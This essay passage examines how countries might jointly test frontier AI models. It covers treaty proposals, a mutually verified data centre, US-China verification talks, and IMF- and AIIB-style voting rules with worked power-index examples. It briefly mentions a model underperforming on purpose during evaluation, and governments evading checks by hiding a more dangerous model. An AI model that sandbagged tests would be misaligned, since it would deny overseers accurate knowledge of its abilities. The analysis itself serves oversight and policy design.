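The partners' best source of leverage is outside the organisation. MacAskill suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold the equipment that American chipmaking depends on. He concedes that many such threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. Still, chips could give partners the kind of leverage that Panama got from its territory. The Netherlands, for example, has the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

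The plan is less useful as a template for testing. Its draft treaty requires extensive tests, but the project would be testing models that it had paid to build. The American majority under the interim terms could also last for almost two decades, because members would have until five years after developing AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, to agree on permanent terms.

### A treaty with two vetoes

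Scher and colleagues propose limiting AI by limiting the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model V3. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission, and anything smaller would not.

Members would have to move every large group of AI chips to declared sites that inspectors could visit. The limit for an undeclared group is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so the treaty can exempt small groups.

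An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The council would act only by consensus, so nothing would change if its members disagreed. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one country suspects another of cheating. Unless the article on inspections overrides the consensus rule, a country could block an inspection of its own site, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

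Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the director-general could lower the limits on training at once if delay would create a security risk. The change would last for 30 days unless the council extended it, so either member of the council could let it lapse by withholding consent. This reverses the default in occupied Austria, where most laws took effect unless all four powers objected.

A deadlocked council would favour whichever country wanted faster AI development, because the treaty's limits on computation weaken over time. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, developers have needed roughly a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same level of ability. After a two-year deadlock, a developer could do with the permitted 10^24 operations what had previously taken about nine times as many, unless the treaty's ban on research into better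 methods had stopped that progress.

Other countries could join the treaty, but the council would decide whether to give them seats. Until then, the council could invite them to its debates and show them secret information without giving them a vote. Singapore, which led all three of the AI institutes' joint tests, would start with no say in the limits. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster, which is true when the members agree.

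### Inspectors inside laboratories

The draft treaty would also place inspectors where models are trained. A training run that needed permission could start only after American and Chinese inspectors there had both approved it in writing. They would see all the training code and data, but could not take data or storage devices away, and would check that the developer used only approved methods. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying behaviour.

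Inspectors can see things that an outside tester querying a finished model cannot, such as what went into the training and whether the developer changed its plans halfway through. They also need no new technology. Scher and colleagues argue that remote checks are not yet reliable, because an owner could decline to update a chip's software, so inspectors must begin with physical access to the chips.

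Harack and colleagues accept that governments could send inspectors comparatively soon, but would not let an agreement depend on them, because an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped after a test. Where secrecy matters most, they suggest that inspectors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years, or even live in isolation at a closed site. They expect isolation to be unworkable in most situations.

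People are also poor at reading very large files. A finished model or its training data can run to many terabytes, so an inspector would depend on software tools for most of what they learned. Harack and colleagues think human judgement is more useful for small items, such as a developer's plan for using a model.

Microsoft and Huawei have set a milder precedent by letting governments study their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But access to an operating system's source code is a poor guide to how either country would react to foreign inspectors reading the complete recipe for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and the Khan case shows how much one insider can take.

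Inspectors would be easier to accept in a testing facility, where they could check, without needing the training code, how a company set up a test, which version of the model it supplied and who logged in.

### How a mutually verified data centre would work

Harack and colleagues looked for a way for one government to check whether another government's AI model breaks an agreed rule, when neither will hand its secrets to the other. The owner wants to protect the model's weights, and the checker wants to protect its test questions. Under the proposal, both would send this material to a building that neither controls alone.

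1. The two governments build a data centre together, preferably in a country that is not strongly aligned with either. Both inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.
2. At the owner's own data centre, the equipment produces a cryptographic commitment to the model. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the model, but anyone who has it can later tell whether a model is the same one.
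3. The owner encrypts the model and sends it to the shared data centre. In the strictest version, the owner's hardware locks the model with two keys, one from each side, so that neither can open it alone.
4. The checker sends its tests, also encrypted. Before anything runs, both sides review the program that will apply the tests to the model.
5. The machines open the model and the tests using confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that lets a program work on private data while its operators see only the results. They compare the model with its fingerprint and then run the tests.
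6. Only the agreed result comes out. It could be as little as a yes or a no to the question of whether the model complied.
7. The machines wipe their memory. If the model was locked with two keys, the checker now gives the owner its key, and the owner can use its own copy.

| Item | Does the model's owner see it? | Does the checker see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, except while the double lock is on | No |
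| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Program that runs the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware of the data centre | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes |

Neither government has to hand over its model, because the other never receives a copy it can read. When both have models to check, they can swap roles.

Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device in the building if someone attacks the site. The host country would therefore gain little by seizing it. Harack and colleagues suggest building several centres in different countries so that no host could win concessions by threatening a shutdown.

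The double lock would give a checker unusual power. The checker could withhold its key if the results looked inconsistent, and an owner that had spent heavily on training would want to settle the matter quickly. If the agreement collapsed, the owner might never recover the locked model. A lead party is unlikely to accept these terms at the start, but a testing facility could leave out the second lock and keep the rest of the procedure.

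Cryptography could also enforce a voting rule. Harack and colleagues discuss this for licences that allow AI chips to run. Each party would hold part of the power to issue a licence, and the chips would accept a licence only if enough parties took part. If all of them had to take part, each would have a veto, and destroying one party's key would block all future licences. A rule such as four out of five would avoid that. The host government of a testing facility could still seize the building or give orders to its own citizens, but it could not cast the other parties' votes.

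### What the data centre cannot yet do

A model's fingerprint proves that the tested model is the one the owner committed to, but not that the owner has no other. A government could submit a well-behaved model and keep a more dangerous one at home. To rule this out, Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect and monitor all the relevant hardware, including the owner's own data centres. That is a far larger concession than sending one encrypted file abroad.

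The security is not good enough yet either. Harack and colleagues write that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that joint inspection would make them harder. Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a government could attempt. Harack and colleagues still think construction could plausibly start straight away, and that a few years of serious effort could make it possible to check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres.

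Other researchers are still working on basic parts of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for recording what goes in and out of a group of AI computers when the two sides have no processor that both trust. The record is raw evidence of what the computers did, and someone would still have to check it against the rules.

A single yes-or-no result also hides mistakes in the test. In the institutes' 2024 pilot, the testers found such mistakes by reading each other's code and the model's answers. The shared data centre would let both sides read the code, but the checker would not see the answers. Human assessors could read some of the answers if the owner agreed, but this would bring back the problem of assessors remembering what they read. A model might also do badly on purpose, which Harack and colleagues list as an open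 problem in evaluation.

These weaknesses matter less for a facility whose members are allies. It could find out what a submitted model can do without proving that no hidden model exists. It would need to keep the weights from leaking to partners and the test questions from leaking to developers, and the procedure addresses both.

Researchers from China and the West have begun to ask which checks their governments might accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify and the limits of verification. They argue that verification can make each side more confident that the other is keeping its commitments, which could help them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

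Shih and colleagues would start by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. "We test for dangerous skills" is too vague, for example, but a government could check the claim that a developer ran a named test on every model above a certain size before release. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want officials and companies to help test them before anyone settles on an arrangement.

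### Testing in parallel

A simpler alternative is to have no joint body. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks the two countries probably cannot agree on binding rules with real force at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country tests its own models because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. They would share information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

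Sheehan thinks the United States and China can learn from each other, because American researchers have more experience with safety tests of frontier models, while Chinese regulators have run a system of compulsory registration and testing for several years. He also warns that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it. He would share methods that improve safety far more than ability, such as one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and keep discussions general where the details were too risky.

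His strongest point is that the exchange does not depend on trust. If Chinese officials said that they took a risk very seriously, American experts could question them for a few hours and judge whether they had thought hard about it and built safeguards. Knowing that would make each side less likely to assume that the other was racing ahead without precautions.

Under parallel testing, each country would still judge its own models, and a government could understand a risk well and release the model anyway. The two sets of results might not be comparable, since even friendly institutes had trouble matching their scores. Parallel testing also offers nothing to a country that has no frontier models and wants to know about someone else's.

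Sheehan would refuse to trade American export controls on chips for Chinese promises about safety, because he thinks half-hearted concessions would not produce real work. He is probably right about the quality of the work, but refusing would also remove the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for access to Chinese models. He accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology moves in a dangerous direction.

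*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a more formal structure, though for handling accidents and attacks, not for testing. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would start work in phases. IAPS adapted the format from talks on safety at sea that the two countries' armed forces already hold. A subgroup that reviewed incidents together would at least give both sides practice in examining the same evidence.

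### The politics in December 2026

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing of AI models before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passed agreed thresholds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

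The call divided the network that runs the joint tests. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission signed it, but the United States, Britain, France and Japan did not. China and India did not sign either. Britain may still sign, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

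The United States and China have moved towards something like Sheehan's modest version. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI after a summit there in May, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The White House confirmed the dialogue after a second summit in September. It also announced a channel for reporting incidents, but it was unclear what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

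Testing was on the US-China agenda by November. Before a summit in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the newspaper that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the dialogue's own November session had taken place.

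The summit did produce one understanding. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

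In Shenzhen, Trump also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. His government's attempt in September to see new models before Britain's institute did is consistent with that position. Vice President Vance has given a different reason for caution. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Better verification could help address Vance's concern, but it would not address an objection to international rules as such.

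That rules out any design that needs an American signature soon, including MacAskill's plan and the treaty by Scher and colleagues. An exchange of test methods is feasible, and so is a facility without either superpower. The 21 governments could immediately test models with public weights, including the best Chinese ones, which are only months behind the leading American models. To test unreleased models, they would need cooperation from companies over which they have little legal power, but they could make a test by their facility a condition of selling in their markets.

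## Boards and voting rules compared, with a worked example

The United States ran the Panama Canal Commission with five of its nine seats, while NASA can settle many disputes on the space station without holding more votes than anyone else. A lead party's control therefore depends on its share of the votes, who has a seat, which decisions are reserved matters, and what happens when members cannot agree.

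| Body | Seats | Votes | Reserved matters | When members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI institutes' network, 2024 | Ten members | No voting rule | None | No rule; members dropped a new name that some opposed |
| Panama Canal Commission, 1979 | Five Americans, four Panamanians | One each, but the Americans voted as the Pentagon directed | None on the board | The American majority decides |
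| Intelsat, 1964 | Members with a quota of 1.5%, alone or in a group | United States 61% | 14 matters, needing 12.5 votes more than the largest member held | For some early decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Governors for the larger investors or groups of investors | By investment share, at most 40% each | Important decisions, needing two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors | All governors but three could pass the measure, however few votes they held |
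| Space station, 1998 | Five partners | No weighted votes; consensus | Partners' agreed rights and political disputes, which the chair cannot decide | The NASA chair decides most operating questions |
| Urenco, 1970 | Three governments | One each | A fixed list, all by unanimity | Arbitration, unless a government objects on security grounds |
| Eurodif, 1975 | Shareholders from five countries | By shares; France 53% if it directed Sofidif's votes | No treaty list | The French majority decides |
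| Berlin, 1945 | Four powers | One each | Everything, by unanimity | Appeal to the same four governments |

In Panama, the lead party never needed a partner's vote, while in Berlin any one power could block any decision. Intelsat's rules fell between the two. Urenco's vetoes have lasted half a century, probably more because its three governments are on friendly terms and the vetoes cover few subjects than because of the rule itself.

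A lead party that expects its share to fall can also protect itself by raising the threshold for important decisions. The United States tried this at Intelsat in 1967 by proposing a two-thirds majority, but failed. It had much more success at the International Monetary Fund.

### How a veto survives a falling share

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. It gives its 191 members votes mainly according to the size of their economies. The United States had about 33% of the votes at the start, according to *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990). During the founding negotiations, the United States proposed requiring an 80% majority for many decisions, so that it could block those it disliked. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted simple majorities. The two sides compromised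 on special majorities for a limited set of subjects.

That set grew as the American share shrank. In 1977 the United States agreed to let its share fall below 20%, to make room for oil exporters, but only after members had extended an 85% requirement to about thirty types of decision. A country needs more than 20% of the votes to block a decision alone under an 80% rule, but just over 15% under an 85% rule.

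The United States now has 16.49% of the IMF's votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. The other members together have 83.51%, 1.49 points too few to pass a decision that requires 85%. No other country can veto such a decision alone. Japan and China, the next largest, hold 12.2% between them and would need a third country to block one.

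According to the IMF (2016), members need 85% of the votes to change quotas, sell gold or expel a country, but only 70% to set interest charges or suspend a member's voting rights. The United States has enough votes to block the 85% decisions alone, but not the 70% ones. Amending the founding articles takes 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members. Abolishing the 85% rule would require such an amendment, so the United States could block that too.

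It has used this power to keep voting shares as they are. In 2019 it alone stopped a redistribution of voting rights that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019). In October 2026, Reuters reported that American and other Western officials were still holding back changes that would give China more votes at the IMF and the World Bank (*China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, The Standard). The officials argued that members had not reached a consensus and that China lacked transparency.

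China's dissatisfaction with its share helped motivate it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016. The United States is not a member. China has 26.4% of the AIIB's votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

The bank's founding articles, as printed by the UK Government, require a "Super Majority" for the largest decisions, meaning two-thirds of the governors, who must together hold three-quarters of the votes. Each member appoints one governor. The members other than China hold 73.6% of the votes, so they cannot elect or remove the bank's president without China. Major operational and financial policies also require three-quarters of the votes. The directors approve the budget and yearly plan by an ordinary majority, so China needs allies for those decisions.

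China's share has not fallen as America's did. It was 26.06% at the founding, according to the Center for Global Development. But China is only 1.4 points above the threshold for vetoing decisions alone. If other members received enough new votes to increase the total by 6%, and China received none, its share would fall to 24.9% and it would lose that veto.

A veto lets a country block decisions but not make them alone. The United States cannot pass anything at the IMF by itself, and could not in the 1940s, when it held about a third of the votes. But a veto is enough for a country that is content with the existing rules, as a testing facility's lead party would be if it had written the first tests and scoring methods.

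### Counting the votes that matter

Shares of votes can be misleading, so researchers use measures of voting power. One of the commonest is the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, set out in 1965. It starts from a list of every combination of members that could pass a measure. In each of these winning combinations, some members are critical, meaning that the measure would fail if they left. The index is calculated as follows:

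A member's index = the number of winning combinations in which that member is critical ÷ the sum of these numbers for all members

Suppose a testing facility has four members. A, the lead party, has 52% of the votes, B has 24%, C has 14% and D has 10%. B, C and D together hold 48%, so only the eight combinations that include A can reach a threshold above half. The table lists the critical members in each of the eight under three rules: a simple majority, Intelsat's 1964 rule (A's votes plus 12.5 percentage points, or 64.5%), and two-thirds of the votes (66.7%).

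| Members in favour | Votes | Critical: simple majority | Critical: A plus 12.5 | Critical: two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | A | Fails | Fails |
| A, B | 76 | A | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 66 | A | A, C | Fails |
| A, D | 62 | A | Fails | Fails |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 86 | A | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 76 | A | A, C | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A | A |
| **Total** | | A 8 | A 6, B 2, C 2 | A 5, B 3, C 1, D 1 |

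Under a simple majority, A is critical eight times and no other party is ever critical. A's index is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, so it has all the voting power and its partners have none, despite their 48%.

Under Intelsat's rule, the counts add up to 10, so A has 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, B and C have 0.2 each, and D has 0. A and D together have 62 votes, 2.5 too few to win, and every winning combination that includes D would also win without it. D would pay a tenth of the costs for votes that could never change a result. Luxembourg once had votes without any influence in what is now the Council of the European Union (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

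Under the two-thirds rule, A has a voting power of 0.5, B has 0.3, and C and D have 0.1 each. C has the same power as D despite having 40% more votes, because A and C together fall less than one vote short of the threshold.

Now suppose that A's share falls to 40%, and that B has 28%, C has 18% and D has 14%. Under a simple majority:

- A can win with any one partner. The three pairs fail if either member leaves, which adds 3 to A's count and 1 to each partner's.
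- A can win with any two partners. These three combinations fail only if A leaves, which adds 3 more to A's count.
- B, C and D can win without A, since they have 60 votes between them. They fail if any of the three leaves, which adds 1 to each partner's count.
- All four can win together, and no single departure would stop them.

A's count is 6 and each partner's is 2, for a total of 12. A's index is therefore 0.5, and each partner's is one-sixth. Losing 12 points of vote share has halved A's power.

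The same cut makes no difference under the two-thirds rule. The same five combinations win, A's power index is still 0.5, and the partners without A have only 60 votes, which is short of two-thirds. They could overrule A only if its share fell to a third. The United States could likewise give up votes at the IMF because it kept enough to block major decisions.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Combinations that pass, out of 16 |
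|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A plus 12.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| A plus 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Two-thirds of votes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of votes and three of the four members | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of votes, or three of the four members | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 6 |
| A cut to 40%, simple majority | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 8 |
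| A cut to 40%, two-thirds of votes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

The last column counts how many of the 16 possible combinations of members in favour, including none, can pass a measure. This is a rough guide to how easily the board can act. Requiring both two-thirds of the votes and three members gives the partners more equal power, but only a quarter of the combinations can then pass a measure.

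Small changes in wording can shift a lot of power. Intelsat's lower margin, which applied after 60 days, would raise A's power from 0.6 to 0.7 and halve that of B and C. Forethought's plan for building AI jointly requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, but its draft treaty text omits the founder requirement. In the four-member example, that omission would raise A's power from 0.4 to 0.5 and halve that of C and D.

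The AIIB's formula helps small members with a smaller change to vote shares, by dividing 12% of all votes equally among all members. With 111 approved members, each gets only about 0.1% from this. In a facility with four members, each would get 3%, and the other 88% would follow the original shares. A's share would be 0.88 × 52 + 3 = 48.8%, only 3.2 points lower than before. But B, C and D together could now outvote A, and A's index under a simple majority would fall from 1 to 0.5.

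### What the index leaves out

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real members have allies and rivals. If C always votes with A, the two have 58% of the votes even after A's cut to 40%, and B has no power, although the index gives it one-sixth. If B, C and D always vote together, they have 60% and A has no power. Petróczy's review of earlier work includes studies that account for blocs or members' preferences, and their results can differ sharply from the simple index.

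The index also doesn't show who can block a decision alone. Petróczy calculated that the United States has 23.26% of the voting power at the IMF under a simple majority, well above its share of the votes. Under the 85% rule, its index falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, even though the United States can block an 85% decision alone and the other three cannot. The index is equal because almost every combination of countries that reaches 85% would fall short without Japan, and the calculation treats a country that needs allies to block a decision the same as one that doesn't.

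Formal votes may also be rare. Gianaris reports that the IMF had held only 30 by the middle of 1971, 25 of them before the end of 1953. The chair normally judges the sense of the meeting instead. Members still know what would happen if they voted, so their vote shares influence the compromise, but the index cannot measure how much.

The index's main limitation is that it covers only what the board decides. It leaves out the influence of the staff who draft the options and the host who can switch the machines off. A partner with an index of 0.3 and no access to the computers could have less influence over a test than an engineer with no vote.

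### Which decisions need which rule

With 52% of the votes, A would win every ordinary vote alone. The founders should leave a decision to an ordinary vote only if the partners would accept A making it. In a body of this size, reserved matters should require two-thirds of the votes and three of the four members. A would keep its veto but need two partners instead of one to pass a reserved matter.

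A director should make the decisions that are too urgent or too frequent for the board. The AIIB partly works this way. Its president can approve projects within limits set by a written framework (AIIB, 2026), and its founding articles require three-quarters of the votes to delegate such powers. Once the board has approved the delegation by that margin, individual projects within the limits can go ahead without a board vote.

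| Decision | Who decides | If nobody reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly choice of tests and scoring methods | Reserved matter | The facility runs the competing versions and publishes both sets of results |
| Conduct of each test | Director | Not applicable |
| Publication | Nobody; a fixed date applies | The finding comes out |
| Access to model weights | The owner, then a reserved matter | No access |
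| Admission of members | Reserved matter | The applicant waits |
| Budget | Ordinary vote; large cuts are a reserved matter | Last year's budget continues |
| Security emergencies | Director alone, for a limited time | Suspension of a whole member ends |
| Closure | Reserved matter, with notice | The facility stays open |

**Test design** is where a lead party could most easily bias a result without anyone noticing, so A should not decide it alone. The board should also settle the scoring before it sees any results. If a deadlock kept the old tests in force, A could protect its original methods by refusing to agree. Running both the old and the proposed tests instead would cost more and probably produce some awkward disagreements, but in the institutes' 2024 pilot, the testers found their mistakes through such disagreements.

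**Access to weights** should have the strictest rule because nobody can undo a leak. The model's owner would have to agree first, and then the board. This gives A two ways to block access to its own companies' models, which is acceptable because partners can do most tests by querying a model. The director should be able to withdraw access at once but never to grant it.

**Admission** of a new member changes everyone's power, as it did at Intelsat, and the new member's staff could leak information. Under the AIIB's founding articles, the Board of Governors cannot delegate admission to the directors. A testing facility should also publish its admission criteria, so that an applicant A rejects can at least show which criteria it met.

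**The budget** is a harder case. Intelsat made it a reserved matter, while the AIIB leaves it to an ordinary vote in which no member has a majority. Under an ordinary vote, A could use its 52% to underfund a programme it disliked. But requiring a special majority for every purchase would slow the board down, and A is paying half the bill. One compromise would be to let A win ordinary budget votes but make any cut of more than, say, 10% a reserved matter. A could still refuse to pay, and only a funding commitment of several years would help with that.

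In a **security emergency**, such as a suspected theft, the director should be able to stop a test or block an account without waiting for a meeting. But a temporary measure could become permanent, for example if a partner is locked out during a dispute. An individual's suspension could last until the board lifts it. The suspension of a whole member should end after two weeks unless the other members vote to extend it.

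Closing the facility should be a reserved matter, but that rule would not stop the host from withdrawing its building and money. Regularly copying the test records would limit the damage if it did, and the members would need those copies anyway in case one of them left.

The director would need some protection from A. The AIIB elects its president by Super Majority, so China can veto any candidate. The president serves for five years and can be re-elected once. A testing facility could appoint its director by a reserved vote for a single term, so that the director would not be tempted to please A to win reappointment. If the members could not agree on a successor, a deputy from a partner country could serve as acting director until they did.

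### When a member's own model is under test

A member should recuse itself from votes on findings about its own model, or about a model made by a company in its country. The AIIB has a rule that could be adapted for this. A member with no director of its nationality may send someone to a meeting about a matter that particularly affects it, but that person cannot vote. The bank wrote the rule to give small members a voice. A testing facility could give the same non-voting seat to the model's owner, who could then correct errors and hear the arguments.

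Removing A's votes without changing the other shares would be a mistake. B would then have 24 of the remaining 48 votes, so C and D, with the other half, could pass nothing without B. The winning combinations would be B and C, B and D, or all three, which gives B an index of 0.6 and C and D 0.2 each. Recusing A this way would transfer its veto to B, whose own companies might compete with A's.

On findings, then, each remaining member and each independent member should have one vote. Suppose the three partners sit with three independent experts, and any decision needs four of the six votes. Neither group could decide anything, including a finding against A's model, without at least one vote from the other. Companies should not vote on findings, because a rival has as much reason to want a bad result as the owner has to want a good one.

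The independent members would have to be independent in practice. Gianaris notes that the founders of the IMF and the World Bank chose to make their directors answer to the countries they represented. That suits a bank whose members are deciding how to use their own money, but not experts who judge evidence. If appointing the experts were a reserved matter, A could veto appointments and try to keep a seat empty. The AIIB's directors stay in office until their successors are chosen, and the same rule here would remove the benefit of stalling.

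Recusal stops a member from voting, but the member can still influence a finding in other ways. China has only about 6% of the shares in the World Bank, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that Chinese officials blocked publication of a World Bank report recommending reform of China's state-owned companies, and pressed bank officials to improve China's rating in a major publication. These reports may not be accurate, and the service advises the US Congress, which has its own disputes with China. If they are accurate, the pressure affected the staff and the timetable, and no voting formula would have stopped it.

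The AIIB's founding articles forbid members to try to influence its staff. In 2023 its communications director, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada has suspended its participation indefinitely. The allegation does not prove that the rule failed, but a prohibition alone gives outsiders no way to check whether members obey it.

A publication rule that no single party can stop would need several parts:

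1. The facility announces each test when it begins and names the version of the model, so that a missing result is visible.
2. The owner receives the draft finding and has two weeks to correct factual errors and write a reply, which appears with the finding.
3. Every member receives the final finding at the same moment, a few days before the public does.
4. The finding comes out on the announced date. If the director misses it, any independent member may publish.
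5. Four of the six voting members may delay dangerous details, such as working instructions for an attack, for 60 days at a time. They may not delay the result itself.

The facility should also publish a log of every time a member contacts the staff about an unfinished test. Members would still have private conversations, but an official who wanted a softer finding would have to think about how the request would look.

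The host country's law is the weak point. If the United States classified a result, staff there could face prosecution for releasing it, regardless of the agreement. Giving the result to every government at once would make suppression much harder, but more people would hold sensitive information early. The founders could limit that risk by leaving the dangerous details out of the version they circulate.

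### Whether a lead party would agree

The obvious objection is that no lead party would sign this. A has the models, the money and probably the building, so it can test without partners. Under the proposed rules, foreigners and independent experts could publish a damaging finding about one of A's most valuable companies, and A could attend the meeting but not vote. The Trump administration would almost certainly refuse today.

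Part of the reply is that A would keep the powers it has the best reason to want. It could veto access to weights, new members and changes to the rules, and it could pass an ordinary budget alone. A would give up control of the findings, but findings it controlled would be less useful to everyone, including A. A foreign government would have little reason to believe the facility when it cleared an American model unless the facility could also have failed one. American companies that want to sell abroad would gain from a result that buyers trusted, particularly if it spared the companies a separate test in every country.

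Lead parties have also accepted smaller shares when they got something in return. The Congressional Research Service says the United States chose to let its share at the IMF and the World Bank fall, which allowed new countries to join and reduced what it had to pay while protecting its veto. Forethought lists cost-sharing and access to foreign talent among the reasons for the United States to join an international project, and argues that partners' threats need not be as credible when they ask for less. The IMF precedent only partly supports such a deal, because the United States gave up votes there but kept its veto, whereas the publication rule would require it to give up the power to block findings.

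Partners could therefore ask for less at first. The publication rule could initially cover only models whose weights are already public, where A has few secrets to protect, and extend to unreleased models once the facility had handled a few difficult findings without a leak. Partners could also accept A's veto on other matters, but only until a date set in the founding agreement, because the IMF's members have learned that a party can use its veto to keep that veto for decades.

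If A still refused, the partners could start without it on public models and apply the same rules to themselves. A would later have to decide whether to join a body whose rules it had not written. If A would concede only one thing, the partners should choose the fixed publication date over a larger share of the votes. In the four-member example, they could gain a point of vote share and still have no power under a simple majority, but a finding published on time can affect a government's decision whoever holds the majority.

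## How partners move from observing to running the facility

A partner can check the facility's published findings only if its own staff know how to build and run the tests. The founding agreement therefore needs to set out how partners will move from watching the lead party work to doing the work themselves, and a rule for when each partner advances.

### The stages

Partners could learn in five stages and then either direct the facility or open their own site. They would vote on the yearly choice of tests from the start, whatever stage their staff had reached.

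| Stage | What it adds | Design authority | Infrastructure authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | A view of how the lead party chooses, runs and scores tests | None | None |
| Seconding staff | Practice under the lead party's managers | None | None |
| Writing tests | Tasks about the partner's own risks and languages | Over the tasks, but not the scoring | None |
| Running tests in the lead party's environment | The ability to repeat a test, vary it and find its faults | No change | Partial, if the agreement guarantees machine time |
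| Leading a strand | Control of one subject, such as fraud | Passes for that subject | No change |
| Directing the facility | Control of the daily work | Passes for every subject, within the board's rules | Stays with the host |
| Running a second site | Machines that the host cannot switch off | No change | Passes, except for access to closed models |

Observers learn little if they see only finished reports. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look fine, and only the full record of the agent's steps would show that it made a serious mistake along the way. Observers should get those records, including the ones from failed runs.

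Secondment, or lending staff to the lead party, could help both sides. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the government struggles to hire testers because they can easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Staff on a partner's payroll would ease that shortage. The partner gains only if its staff return, so it should send people in overlapping terms and have each train a successor.

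A partner that writes tests controls the tasks but not how anyone scores them, which was Kenya's position in a July 2025 exercise. Partners don't have to write tests before they run them, and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the same exercise without writing any. The agreement has to guarantee partners a number of hours on the machines, or the lead party could take the machines back at any time.

**Leading a strand** is the first stage at which the lead party gives up some control. The partner now defines the harm, picks the automatic judge and writes the analysis, and the lead party's staff follow the partner's rules. The four earlier stages don't require this, so a lead party could comfortably stay at them for decades.

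The last two rows of the table give a partner different kinds of control. A foreign director of an American site would have design authority, but the US government could still switch off the machines. A second site avoids that problem only if the partner owns its machines or rents them on firm terms. Adan and colleagues found no company or charity programme for outside researchers whose published terms offer long-term access with automatic renewal. Rich countries rely on such help too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even a site with its own computers would depend on others for access to models whose weights are not public.

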